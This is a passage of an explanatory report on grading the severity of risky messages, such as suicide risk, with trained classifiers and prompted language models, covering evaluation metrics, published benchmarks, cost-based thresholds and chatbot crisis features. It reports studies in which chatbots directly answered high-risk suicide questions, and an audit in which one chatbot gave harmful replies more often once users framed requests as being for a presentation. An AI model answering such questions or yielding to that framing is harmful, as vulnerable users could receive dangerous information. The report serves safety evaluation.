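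This looks like a large improvement, but the researchers tested each model on held-out parts of its own dataset, so the second test included new material with machine-made labels. Unless they kept all paraphrases of a post together in either the training set or the test set, the model may have been trained on near-copies of its test items.

The results also do not establish whether using two heads works better than using one. Yang and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a model to measure what each contributes. Removing the layers that relate the posts to each other lowered macro F1 from 0.519 to 0.502, and removing statistics such as post length lowered it to 0.509. They conclude that the ablations confirm the value of the two heads and the three losses, but they never removed a head or a loss, so the combination remains plausible without having been tested directly.

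### Do ordinal losses help?

Other researchers have compared ordinal and plain models more directly. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, trained the same language model in several ways on 9,553 Instagram bullying comments that five annotators had graded as mild, moderate or severe. Besides CORAL and CORN, they tried a loss called EMD, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the label and penalizes probability more the further it lies from that label. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, tested an ordinal head on 1,635 posts graded for suicide risk. Tang and colleagues replaced SIGMA's linked, ordered outputs with eight independent classifiers.

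| Study | Plain classifier | Ordinal model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | 0.682 | CORN 0.674, EMD 0.665, CORAL 0.591 | Macro F1 |
| Shelat and colleagues | 0.758 | 0.736 | Weighted F1 |
| Tang and colleagues, text only | 0.727 | 0.746 | Agreement on total score |

The one positive result is the hardest to interpret. SIGMA had only 163 interviews for training, and the difference of 0.019 is smaller than the variation between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The ordered version also did better when the researchers added audio and video, but those versions reused the trained text model, so they are not independent confirmation. The comparison also changed two things at once, the order of the answers and the shared severity scale.

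The negative results have limits too. Shelat and colleagues found that the same ordinal head helped on a different model. On their data, the ordinal head lost by 0.022, but two runs of an identical recipe differed by nearly as much, 0.018. F1 also counts a one-level error the same as a three-level error, so it doesn't measure whether ordinal models avoid the worst mistakes. Still, the results show that an ordinal loss doesn't always improve performance. CORAL's large deficit on the bullying comments is a particular reason to test CORAL before relying on it.

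Focal loss, one of the three ingredients in the dual-head model, did not reliably beat plain cross-entropy. Shelat and colleagues tried six settings, and only one did better. When they repeated that setting with two other random starting points, it did worse both times. A loss that gives rare classes more weight brought a small, consistent gain, but in detecting 24 risk and protective factors rather than in predicting the risk level.

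The choice of labels may matter more than the choice of loss function. Bisharat and colleagues also trained a model on the full distribution of annotators' ratings, so that a comment with three votes for "moderate" and two for "severe" had targets of 0.6 and 0.4. Macro F1 rose only from 0.685 to 0.696, but the predicted probabilities came much closer to the annotators' ratings. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, fell from 0.294 to 0.155.

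Most of that improvement was available without retraining. Dividing the original model's raw scores by a single number, a correction called temperature scaling, brought the Brier score down to 0.182. A correction with 12 adjustable numbers brought it down to 0.144. But even with these corrections, the model's uncertainty was barely better than a coin flip at identifying which comments divided the annotators. A spread like A's in the earlier table is therefore better evidence about many similar messages than about a single message.

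### Prompting with a written rubric

A developer can also skip training, give a language model the written scale and ask it for a grade. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses this method to grade medical advice from chatbots. Its rubric describes levels 1, 3 and 5 for each type of harm, and the grading model may choose 2 or 4 for cases in between. For inappropriate treatment advice, suggesting a saline rinse is level 1 and telling someone to stop their insulin is level 5. The overall grade is the highest grade given for any type of harm, because summing the ordinal levels would let several trivial problems outweigh a catastrophic one.

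Prompting a language model takes few labelled examples, and the developer can revise a definition in an afternoon. In the available comparisons, though, prompting was less accurate than training. Two language models given the annotators' rubric scored 0.443 and 0.612 on the bullying comments, below the plain classifier's 0.682. Neither was a frontier model (the weaker was GPT-4o mini, from 2024), so the gap may be smaller or absent with current frontier models.

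Written definitions can also help a trained model. Shelat and colleagues gave a small model the clinical definition of each risk factor and trained it to judge whether a post matched. Macro F1 rose from 0.380 to 0.617, by far the largest gain from any of the 31 techniques they tested. They did not try this on the risk levels, but a developer could do so with written criteria for each level.

If a prompted model answers with a single word, the developer can read off the probability of each possible word, as Bisharat and colleagues did. This works poorly for models that write out their reasoning first, probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at 0 or 1. A version trained to give only the label had scores that matched its accuracy to within about 4 percentage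 points on average.

### Choosing a method

The evidence supports some rough rules:

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| A few hundred graded messages or fewer | Prompt a strong language model with the rubric, and keep the graded messages for testing |
| A thousand or more | Train a plain classifier, then see whether CORN or CORAL beats it |
| Very few messages at the top level | Collect more real ones, then try giving that level more weight |
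| A need for probabilities | Use a model that answers without written reasoning, and correct its scores on held-out data |
| Several harms | Give each harm its own severity output |

With small datasets, a developer should train each version several times with different random starting points, because one version may outperform another by chance. The developer should also keep all of one person's messages in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a model may score well by recognising individual writers.

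Giving rare levels more weight conflicts with the need for probabilities. Suppose 5% of messages of some type are truly above level 2, and the developer counts each of those ten times in the loss. The best output for the model is then no longer 0.05 but

(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.34

The extra weight may help the model find rare emergencies, but anyone who reads 0.34 as a probability will overestimate the danger nearly sevenfold. The developer then has to correct the scores using messages in which emergencies are as rare as they are among real users.

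## Testing whether the grades are right

To test a graded classifier, a developer runs it on messages that were not in its training data and compares its grades with those of human annotators. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of messages on which the two match exactly. As with ASTRA, accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses many rare cases. If only five of 100 messages come from people at risk, a classifier that grades every message "none" is 95% accurate. Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is a serious flaw when the grades are ordered.

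### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers grade the same ten posts from 0 (no suicidal thoughts) to 3 (a plan or an intention to act):

| Annotators' level | Grades from A | Grades from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (three posts) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 3 |
| 1 (two posts) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 (two posts) | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| 3 (three posts) | 2, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Both get six posts right. A misses the other four by one level, whereas B calls two harmless posts emergencies and two emergencies harmless. Here is how they compare on five common measures:

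| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean error, in levels | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Adjacent accuracy | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 0.86 | −0.24 |

The mean error is the average distance between the classifier's grade and the annotators'. Adjacent accuracy is the share of grades within one level of the annotators'.

Macro F1 ranks the wrong classifier higher. The F1 for one level is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). At level 0, A has two hits, one false alarm and one miss, so its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. A's scores for levels 0 to 3 are 0.67, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67, which average 0.58. B scores only 0.33 at levels 0 and 3 but 1 at both middle levels, so its average is 0.67.

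Macro F1 is still useful because never predicting a rare level lowers the score as much as never predicting a common one. But it doesn't account for the order of the levels, so a developer needs to report it alongside a measure that does.

The mean error accounts for order but can hide failures on rare levels. In the example with 100 messages, suppose the five from people at risk are all at level 3. The classifier that always outputs "none" has a mean error of only 0.15. If the developer calculates the mean error separately for each of the two levels and then averages the results, it is 1.5. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction* (2026), which grades monsters for tabletop role-playing games, reports both versions.

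### Calculating quadratic weighted kappa

QWK compares a classifier's squared errors with those it would make by chance:

QWK = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors expected by chance)

"By chance" means that the classifier uses each grade as often as before but assigns the grades to posts at random. A and B both use grade 0 three times, 1 twice, 2 twice and 3 three times. The annotators placed three posts at level 0, and on average 3 × 3 / 10, or 0.9, of those posts would receive a grade of 3 at random. Each such post has a squared error of 9, which adds 8.1 to the expected total. Doing the same calculation for every other combination of level and grade brings the total to 29.

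The squares of A's four one-level errors add up to 4, so its QWK is 1 − 4/29, or 0.86. The squares of B's four three-level errors add up to 36, so its QWK is 1 − 36/29, or −0.24. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, so B does worse than chance despite being right about most posts.

QWK also depends on which posts are in the test. Suppose a third classifier grades ten posts, five that belong at level 1 and five at level 2, and mistakes two from each level for the other. Its accuracy is 0.60 and its mean error is 0.4, the same as A's. But random grades would produce a total squared error of only 5, so QWK is 1 − 4/5, or 0.20. A higher QWK on a different set of posts therefore doesn't show that a classifier is better. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) shows that QWK can be unstable or misleading depending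 on the size of the dataset, the balance of classes and the range of scores.

QWK and the mean error also treat all the steps on a scale as equal. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) reject that assumption in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*. In their metric, the distance between two levels grows with the number of items that fall between them. That makes sense for some scales, but it fits suicide risk poorly, because confusing a harmless post with a plan would count as a smaller error if the collection happened to contain few posts in between.

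Because no single number is enough, a developer should publish the full table of annotators' levels against the classifier's grades, so that anyone can calculate all of these measures.

### Grading posts from a suicide forum

Krishnan and colleagues used such measures to compare several ways of grading suicide risk. Of their 516 Reddit posts, one psychiatrist placed 127 at Indicator, 54 at Ideation, 123 at Behavior and 212 at Attempt. The researchers tested OpenAI's moderation scores, classifiers trained on the posts themselves, and language models that received a prompt with clinical definitions of the four levels. These are some of the results:

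| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | QWK | Adjacent accuracy | High–low F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.000 | 0.586 | 0.565 |
| OpenAI moderation, best version | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.855 | 0.860 |
| Trained on word frequencies | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.833 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.571 | 0.849 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.928 | 0.855 |
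| GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.876 | 0.789 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.656 | 0.880 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.888 | 0.836 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, had the highest accuracy, macro F1 and QWK. Its macro F1 was 42% higher than that of the best moderation baseline, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.519 to 0.599 and 0.354 to 0.439) do not overlap.

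Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. OpenAI's moderation scores and GPT-4o mini were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o mini's macro F1 was almost 0.1 higher. The classifier trained on word frequencies had the second-highest accuracy because it did well on the larger classes, but it never predicted Ideation.

The moderation baseline's main fault was overusing the top level, Attempt. It placed 69 of the 123 Behavior posts there, along with the 21 Ideation posts mentioned earlier. These errors hardly affect the high–low F1, which measures only how well a method finds posts in the two upper levels, Behavior and Attempt.

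The 0.860 on that measure is also less impressive than it looks. About 65% of the posts are in the upper two levels, so a system that called every post "high" would have an F1 of 0.79. The moderation scores improve on that only modestly. GPT-4o mini and Claude Fable 5 fall slightly below 0.79, although they can tell the levels apart far better than a system that gives every post the same answer. Adjacent accuracy has a similar weakness, since a system that placed every post at Behavior would be within one level 75% of the time.

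The differences among the prompted models are less certain than the gap between Haiku and the moderation baseline. Claude Fable 5's interval for macro F1 runs from 0.478 to 0.559 and overlaps with Haiku's. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and those may grade more accurately, but a developer would have to check, because larger or more expensive models were not reliably better here. GPT-4o barely beat GPT-4o mini, and Fable 5 cost about seven times as much per post as Haiku.

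Prompting also beat training in most of these comparisons, but a trained classifier did better on the bullying comments that Bisharat and colleagues used. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Krishnan and colleagues could train on only about 413 posts at a time, compared with several thousand comments in the other study.

### Reasoning, examples and shorter statements

Asking Haiku to reason step by step before choosing a level lowered its macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435 and its QWK from 0.696 to 0.468. A majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Haiku reached a macro F1 of 0.542, slightly below Haiku's original 0.562.

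Examples did improve the grades. The researchers set aside 64 posts to use as examples and tested Haiku on the remaining 452. With 32 examples in the prompt, QWK rose from 0.698 to 0.769 and the mean error fell from 0.529 to 0.440 levels. Macro F1 hardly changed. The examples seem to have helped Haiku put posts in the right order and avoid large errors, without making it equally good at every level.

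The researchers also tested the methods on 405 single sentences that a clinician had written to fit particular categories, from "My shoes are tied" to statements about an attempt in progress. The prompted models did much better on these, with QWK between 0.80 and 0.90, while the moderation scores reached only about 0.40. The sentences were probably easier to grade than the Reddit posts because they were short and clean, and because the researchers had removed another 45 that the clinician had made ambiguous on purpose.

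On this set, the moderation baseline's high–low F1 dropped to between 0.40 and 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the drop to lower-risk statements that the baseline graded too high, but the baseline must also have missed some serious statements. A third of the statements belong to the upper two levels, so a system that called every statement "high" would score 0.50. Grading lower-risk statements too high can't bring the score below that on its own.

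Krishnan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on short, clear text and hurts on long, messy posts. The evidence that it helps on short text is mixed. GPT-5.5, which reasons before it answers, had the best results on the short statements, with a QWK of 0.896. When Haiku reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose from 0.721 to 0.765, but its errors grew from an average of 1.02 levels to 1.18, and its QWK fell from 0.878 to 0.830. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one.

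### How far to trust the benchmark

One psychiatrist wrote the definitions of the levels and the prompt for the language models before grading all 516 posts himself, so he couldn't have adjusted either to fit the results. But a model that follows his prompt will tend to agree with his labels, while the moderation service had no access to his definitions. To show how much this matters, a second team of clinicians would have to write its own definitions and label the posts independently.

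The comparison also can't show that the clinical definitions caused the improvement, because the moderation service and the language models are different systems with different purposes. To isolate the effect of the definitions, the researchers would need to give the same language models a prompt that named the scale without defining anything. They acknowledge that they didn't run this test.

The hand-picked cut-offs for the moderation scores may not have disadvantaged the baseline overall. The researchers chose them after seeing how the scores were distributed across the psychiatrist's levels, which gave the baseline information it would not have had on new posts.

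The most important limit is that nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts. The benchmark measures agreement with a psychiatrist who read one post per person, without an interview or medical history. A classifier could score perfectly and still be poor at predicting suicide attempts. Because every post came from a forum about suicide, the results also provide little evidence of how well these methods would find the rare worrying message among millions of ordinary ones.

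### Why the middle levels look hardest

The overall scores conceal large differences between levels. This table gives the F1 for each level, with the figures for random guessing calculated from the number of posts:

| Level | Posts | Random guessing | OpenAI moderation, best version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 127 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ideation | 54 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
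| Behavior | 123 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | 212 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Both methods did worst on the two middle levels, where the moderation scores were barely better than guessing. Ideation scored low partly because it is rare, since even random guessing does worse on a small class. But Behavior has almost as many posts as Indicator, and Haiku's F1 was still 0.32 lower on Behavior.

*MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in longer exchanges. Experts graded social media posts for risk, and GPT-4o turned each post into a ten-round conversation between a user and a supporter. The researchers then tested six prompted language models and two smaller models trained on the data. The published rates imply that 23 of the 150 test conversations were moderate-risk and 8 were severe.

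| Models | Moderate cases missed | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Six prompted language models | 43.5–78.3% | 0–25% |
| Two trained models | 8.7–17.4% | 100% |

The prompted models missed between 10 and 18 of the 23 moderate cases, but four of them caught every severe one. The trained models did better on moderate cases than on severe ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trained models had adapted too closely to the common moderate cases and failed to learn the rare severe ones. So the level a model misses may depend on its training data, and the middle of a scale is not always the hardest part.

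Summary scores can also be misleading. One of the trained models missed every severe case, even though it tied for the highest accuracy on risk level (0.68) and had the highest Kendall's tau (0.656), which measures how often a model puts pairs of cases in the right order.

These figures are rough because there were only eight severe cases, and a model that catches 70% of severe cases would still catch all eight about 6% of the time. A "miss" here means any wrong label, including one that is too high, so the results don't show that the models underestimated moderate risk. The experts also graded the original posts, and the conversations GPT-4o generated from those posts may have lost some of the signs the grades were based on.

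### Questions about suicide

*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes how Ryan McBain and colleagues tested chatbots' answers to questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by how likely a direct answer was to help someone harm themselves. The questions were sorted by average rating into five levels, from very low to very high risk. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses.

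ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very low-risk ones, while Gemini did so only 25% of the time. Between these extremes, the rate of direct answers did not always fall as risk rose. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports a slightly lower rate, 73%, for low-risk questions. Claude directly answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%.

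McBain and colleagues ran their test in October 2024. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Ash, repeated it on newer models. All three GPT-5 models answered every very low-risk question and about 90% of low-risk ones. They differed more at the upper levels:

| Share of direct answers | Medium risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.9% | 33.6% | 0% |
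| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 56.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's answers became steadily less direct as the risk rose, so a chatbot can respond differently to the middle levels. The later GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones, so progress on this test has not been steady from one model to the next.

The percentages can make caution look more gradual than it is, though. Ash answered medium-risk questions directly 18.3% of the time, but it never did so for eight of the ten, so it must have answered the other two directly about nine times in ten on average. With so few questions at each level, one or two can also change the average a lot. GPT-5.1's 13.7% for very high-risk questions came almost entirely from a single question, which it answered directly 81% of the time.

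The test also doesn't directly measure whether chatbots can grade risk as a classifier does, because the clinicians rated the questions and the chatbots only answered or declined to answer them. A chatbot could rate a question as medium risk, as the clinicians did, and reasonably either answer it or decline. Inconsistent responses to medium-risk questions are a problem for users, but they are only indirect evidence that chatbots can't recognise medium risk.

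Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) review 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* and conclude that chatbots agree with experts at the extremes but fail at intermediate levels. Much of the support for this comes from McBain's study. But in a study of veterans that they also describe, three chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. These errors are at the extremes, so the pattern is less consistent than the review suggests.

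### Weak models, vague boundaries or a continuum

The poor results on middle levels could have at least three causes. The models may be too weak to tell the levels apart, the definitions may not make clear where one level ends, or the levels may be arbitrary divisions of a continuum, with many messages close to a boundary between levels.

There is some evidence about weak models. When two more psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts in the study by Krishnan and colleagues, each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on only two or three, and never by more than one level. Haiku disagreed with the original psychiatrist on 41% of all the posts.

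Noise in the labels probably can't explain that gap. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that a perfect model's QWK can reach at most roughly the square root of the labels' reliability, the share of their variation that isn't error. Haiku's 0.696 would be the ceiling only if the psychiatrist's labels had a reliability of about 0.48. If his agreement of 0.94 with the other psychiatrists is a good estimate of that reliability, the ceiling is about 0.97.

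Uto also shows why a classifier that agrees with annotators as well as they agree with each other may still have room to improve. In one simulation, two noisy raters had a QWK of 0.683 with each other, but a perfect model had a QWK of 0.890 with their rounded average. Averaging cancels some of the raters' errors.

The 20 posts provide little evidence about the middle levels. A random sample of that size would include only about two Ideation posts. The psychiatrists may agree well overall because they agree about the clear cases.

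Vague boundaries probably contribute too. The prompt that Krishnan and colleagues gave the models lists active suicidal thoughts under Behavior, but wanting to die without a plan under Ideation. In the second set, active thoughts without a plan count as Ideation. Either label could reasonably apply to someone who is thinking of killing themselves but hasn't considered how. The benefit of examples fits this explanation, since they can show where the psychiatrist draws a line that his definitions leave unclear.

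A continuum would make the middle levels harder to grade, even with a good model and clear definitions, because they have a boundary on each side. Suppose a model is equally precise at every level, and its grade slips one level too high 20% of the time and one level too low 20% of the time. At a middle level, both slips are possible, so the model is right 60% of the time. At the bottom level the grade can't slip down, and at the top it can't slip up, so the model is right 80% of the time.

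In about 73% of its errors, Haiku was off by one level, compared with 45% for random guessing. Annotators in several earlier studies also mostly disagreed by one level. We would expect this pattern if risk were a continuum, but a weak model or a vague definition would also cause many one-level errors, so the pattern does not settle whether risk is a continuum.

### An experiment to tell them apart

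To separate the three explanations, researchers could first have one group of clinicians rank several hundred messages by severity, using the best–worst comparisons described earlier instead of levels. A second group of clinicians and the model would then independently grade the same messages on the usual scale.

Next, the researchers would make two changes, one at a time, with new clinicians grading the messages after each. They would rewrite an unclear definition without changing where the line is meant to fall. Then they would move the line itself, for example by starting level 2 at frequent thoughts of suicide instead of any such thoughts. The three explanations predict different results:

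| Main cause | Before any change | After a clearer definition | After moving the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Clinicians agree on the middle levels, but the model makes errors even far from the lines | Clinicians still agree, and the model improves little | The model still makes errors far from the new line |
| Vague boundary | Clinicians disagree at the unclear line | Clinicians and the model both agree much more | Disagreement depends on how clear the new definition is |
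| Continuum | Clinicians and the model disagree mostly about messages near a line | Some disagreement near the line remains | The disagreement moves to messages near the new line |

The model might be weak at one boundary while the definition is vague at another, so the researchers should report results for each boundary separately. They should also include many more middle-level messages than a random sample would contain.

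The first step could fail because the clinicians disagree even on the order of the messages. A likely reason for their disagreement would be that the scale combines suicidal desire and planning, which can change separately. Neither a better model nor clearer boundaries would fix that.

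## Turning scores into responses

However finely a classifier grades a message, the chatbot either shows a helpline banner or doesn't. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system starts to act. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss.

### How costs set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a user needs a particular response, meaning that a clinician who read the conversation would want the user to get it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when

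p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose that failing to show a helpline banner to someone who needs it is 50 times as bad as showing an unnecessary one. The threshold for showing it is then 1/51, or about 2%. If failing to alert a friend or relative is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is 1/5, or 20%. The ratio is lower because an unnecessary alert does more harm than an unnecessary banner, though a miss may be just as bad in both cases. If a miss does 50 units of harm in each case, an unnecessary banner does 1 unit and an unnecessary alert does 12.5.

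A user with a probability of 8% should see the banner, but the system shouldn't alert anyone. The system can make both decisions from one probability, but not from one yes-or-no flag. With a flag set at 2%, it would alert the contacts of many people who don't need it, and with a flag set at 20%, it wouldn't show the banner to the user at 8%.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, similarly argue that the right threshold for a clinical tool depends on the situation, so a clinician might set a higher one for referring a patient who has strong support at home.

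With a graded classifier, a developer can also tie each response to a different level. On the scale from 0 (no suicidal thoughts) to 3 (a plan or an intention to act), the system might show the banner if the probability of level 1 or above exceeds 2%, and alert a contact if the probability of level 3 exceeds 20%. Here are the three messages from the earlier example, all with an expected level of 1.8:

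| Message | Probability of level 1 or above | Probability of level 3 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | Banner; exactly at the threshold for an alert |
| B | 100% | 0% | Banner only |
| C | 60% | 60% | Banner and alert |

### When the probabilities are wrong

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of users who score 20% need the response. Calibration can fail when a model is used on a new population, even if the model still ranks people well.

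This happened to OxSATS, a tool built from Swedish records to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after someone comes to hospital for self-harm. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) tested it on 16,130 patients at a hospital in Oxford. In about 73% of comparable pairs, OxSATS gave the higher risk to the patient who died by suicide sooner, which was slightly worse than in Sweden. But it predicted far too many deaths, mainly because suicide was less common among the Oxford patients. The actual number, 106, was 57% of the prediction. After the researchers corrected the formula, predictions matched deaths almost exactly. This was expected because they checked the new version on the same data they had used to correct it, so it still needs a test on other patients.

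If a chatbot's classifier overestimated risk by as much, a 20% threshold would correspond to an actual risk of about 11%. This would in effect count a miss as nearly eight times as bad as a false alarm, instead of the four times the developer had chosen.

The error can be much larger if a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of at-risk and other users. On such data, a score of 0.9 means that messages like this one are nine times as common among at-risk users as among others. If only 0.15% of real users are at risk, the odds before reading the message are about 1 to 666. After reading it they are 9 to 666, a probability of 1.3%, which is below even the 2% threshold for a banner. The calculation assumes that at-risk users write the same way in the training data as in real conversations, so a developer should check the corrected scores on real conversations.

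### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of at-risk users (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). Among a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, the results would be:

| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

About 12% of the flags are correct. Detecting every at-risk user would raise that share to only 13%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 57%.

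The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Here are its estimates for three harms, with the share of flags that would be right if the same classifier judged users or single messages:

| Harm | Share of users | Correct flags on users | Share of messages | Correct flags on messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 12% | 0.05% | 4% |
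| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 12% | 0.03% | 3% |

In a note to these estimates, OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases, a trade-off between precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

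The same arithmetic makes prevalence hard to estimate. The classifier in our example flags 1.13% of users, so a company that counted every flagged user as at risk would overestimate the number more than sevenfold. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially, and it doesn't publish the precision or recall of the system behind them. OpenAI's estimates show that these harms are rare, but a developer shouldn't rely on the exact values.

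A flag that is right 12% of the time justifies a banner, which has a threshold of 2%, but not an alert to a contact. A second check could raise that figure. If a slower model or a human reviewer confirmed 90% of the true flags and rejected 95% of the false ones, 71% of the remaining flags would be right. The gain would probably be smaller, because the second check may misjudge the same messages as the first.

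### What the audit of real conversations measured

The sensitivity and specificity in such calculations usually come from test sets, which may not resemble real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues therefore drew the 20,000 Ash conversations in their audit from real use, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model screened each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two clinical psychologists reviewed any conversation that the model flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed.

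| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Missed by Ash's classifier and reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by the psychologists | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury and not suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

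The failure rate was 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those the judge flagged. Ash did much worse on test sets. For example, it gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10% once the user added that the request was for a presentation. For eating disorders, the figures were 8.4% and 18%.

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets may misestimate how a system performs in real use. That is plausible, but the two sets of figures measure different failures. The test prompts were designed to draw out dangerous information, and Ash had to answer them without its classifier. The audit counted users who received no crisis resources. Most real conversations also contained no risk, which partly explains why the audit's figure was as low as 0.015%.

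The failure rate is more informative when calculated only over the conversations that contained risk. The judge and Ash's classifier both flagged 456 conversations, which the psychologists did not review. If all 456 were real cases, adding the 80 confirmed misses gives 536, and the three failures are about 0.6% of that total. The classifier alone would have caught 85%, or fewer if some of the 456 were false alarms. The low failure rate therefore depended heavily on the chatbot detecting risk that the classifier missed.

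The audit also shows how a threshold changes what researchers find. December's stricter rule made the judge's flags about three times as likely to be right, but it probably left more real cases unreviewed, so finding no failures that month is less reassuring than it seems. Nobody could use the audit to choose a threshold, because that requires measuring both missed cases and false alarms, and the researchers didn't measure false alarms by Ash's classifier.

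### Banners, reviewers and trusted contacts

Anthropic's banner is an example of a response with a low threshold. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. This means a miss is worse than a false alarm, so the threshold in the formula must be below 50%, though Anthropic gives no number.

A false alarm does little harm. The user can dismiss the banner, which then stays away for about two hours, and it has no consequences for the account. Helplines receive nothing from the conversation. The banner can also link to a tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a crisis. Writing one takes about five minutes and requires no account. Because the harm is small, the system can use broad triggers, and Anthropic's crisis protocol includes users who want advice on helping someone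 else in distress.

The Anthropic protocol also mentions a separate procedure for concerns raised outside the automated system, such as a report from another user. In these cases, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. These are judgements of severity, but the protocol doesn't explain which responses they can lead to.

Alerting a friend or relative is a much bigger step. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, human review reduces false alarms, and keeping the notice brief limits the harm each one does. The contact has to accept the role within a week, and either person can end the arrangement later. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, but it acknowledges that a notice may not match what the user is experiencing.

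A false alarm can still affect the user even when a human reviewer catches it. Before a reviewer has looked at the conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. If the reviewer then rejects the flag, the contact hears nothing, but the user has already seen the warning and may be more guarded next time.

Reviewers also can't make up for a poor classifier at this scale. OpenAI's estimates imply about 800 million weekly users, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of them each week would produce 8 million false alarms a week. Trusted Contact covers only people who have signed up, but a company that wanted human review for all users would need a far stricter first stage than it needs to show a banner.

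### The gap between two responses

With thresholds of 2% and 20%, a user at 19% gets the same banner as a user at 3%, while a user at 21% has a relative contacted. Seyedsalehi and Fazel criticise risk categories for this reason. A calibrated probability doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the available responses still differ greatly in severity.

A developer can add a response between them, such as having the chatbot ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. If failing to ask someone who needs it is 15 times as bad as asking someone who doesn't, the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%. The user's answer would also give the system better evidence for deciding whether to go further. But an intermediate response is worth adding only if it differs usefully from those on either side. Showing a slightly larger banner at 10%, for example, would add a threshold without giving anyone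 more help.

It also helps if each response adds to the ones before it. A user whose contact receives an alert should still see the helpline, in case the contact is asleep or the user would rather talk to a stranger.

### What California's law requires

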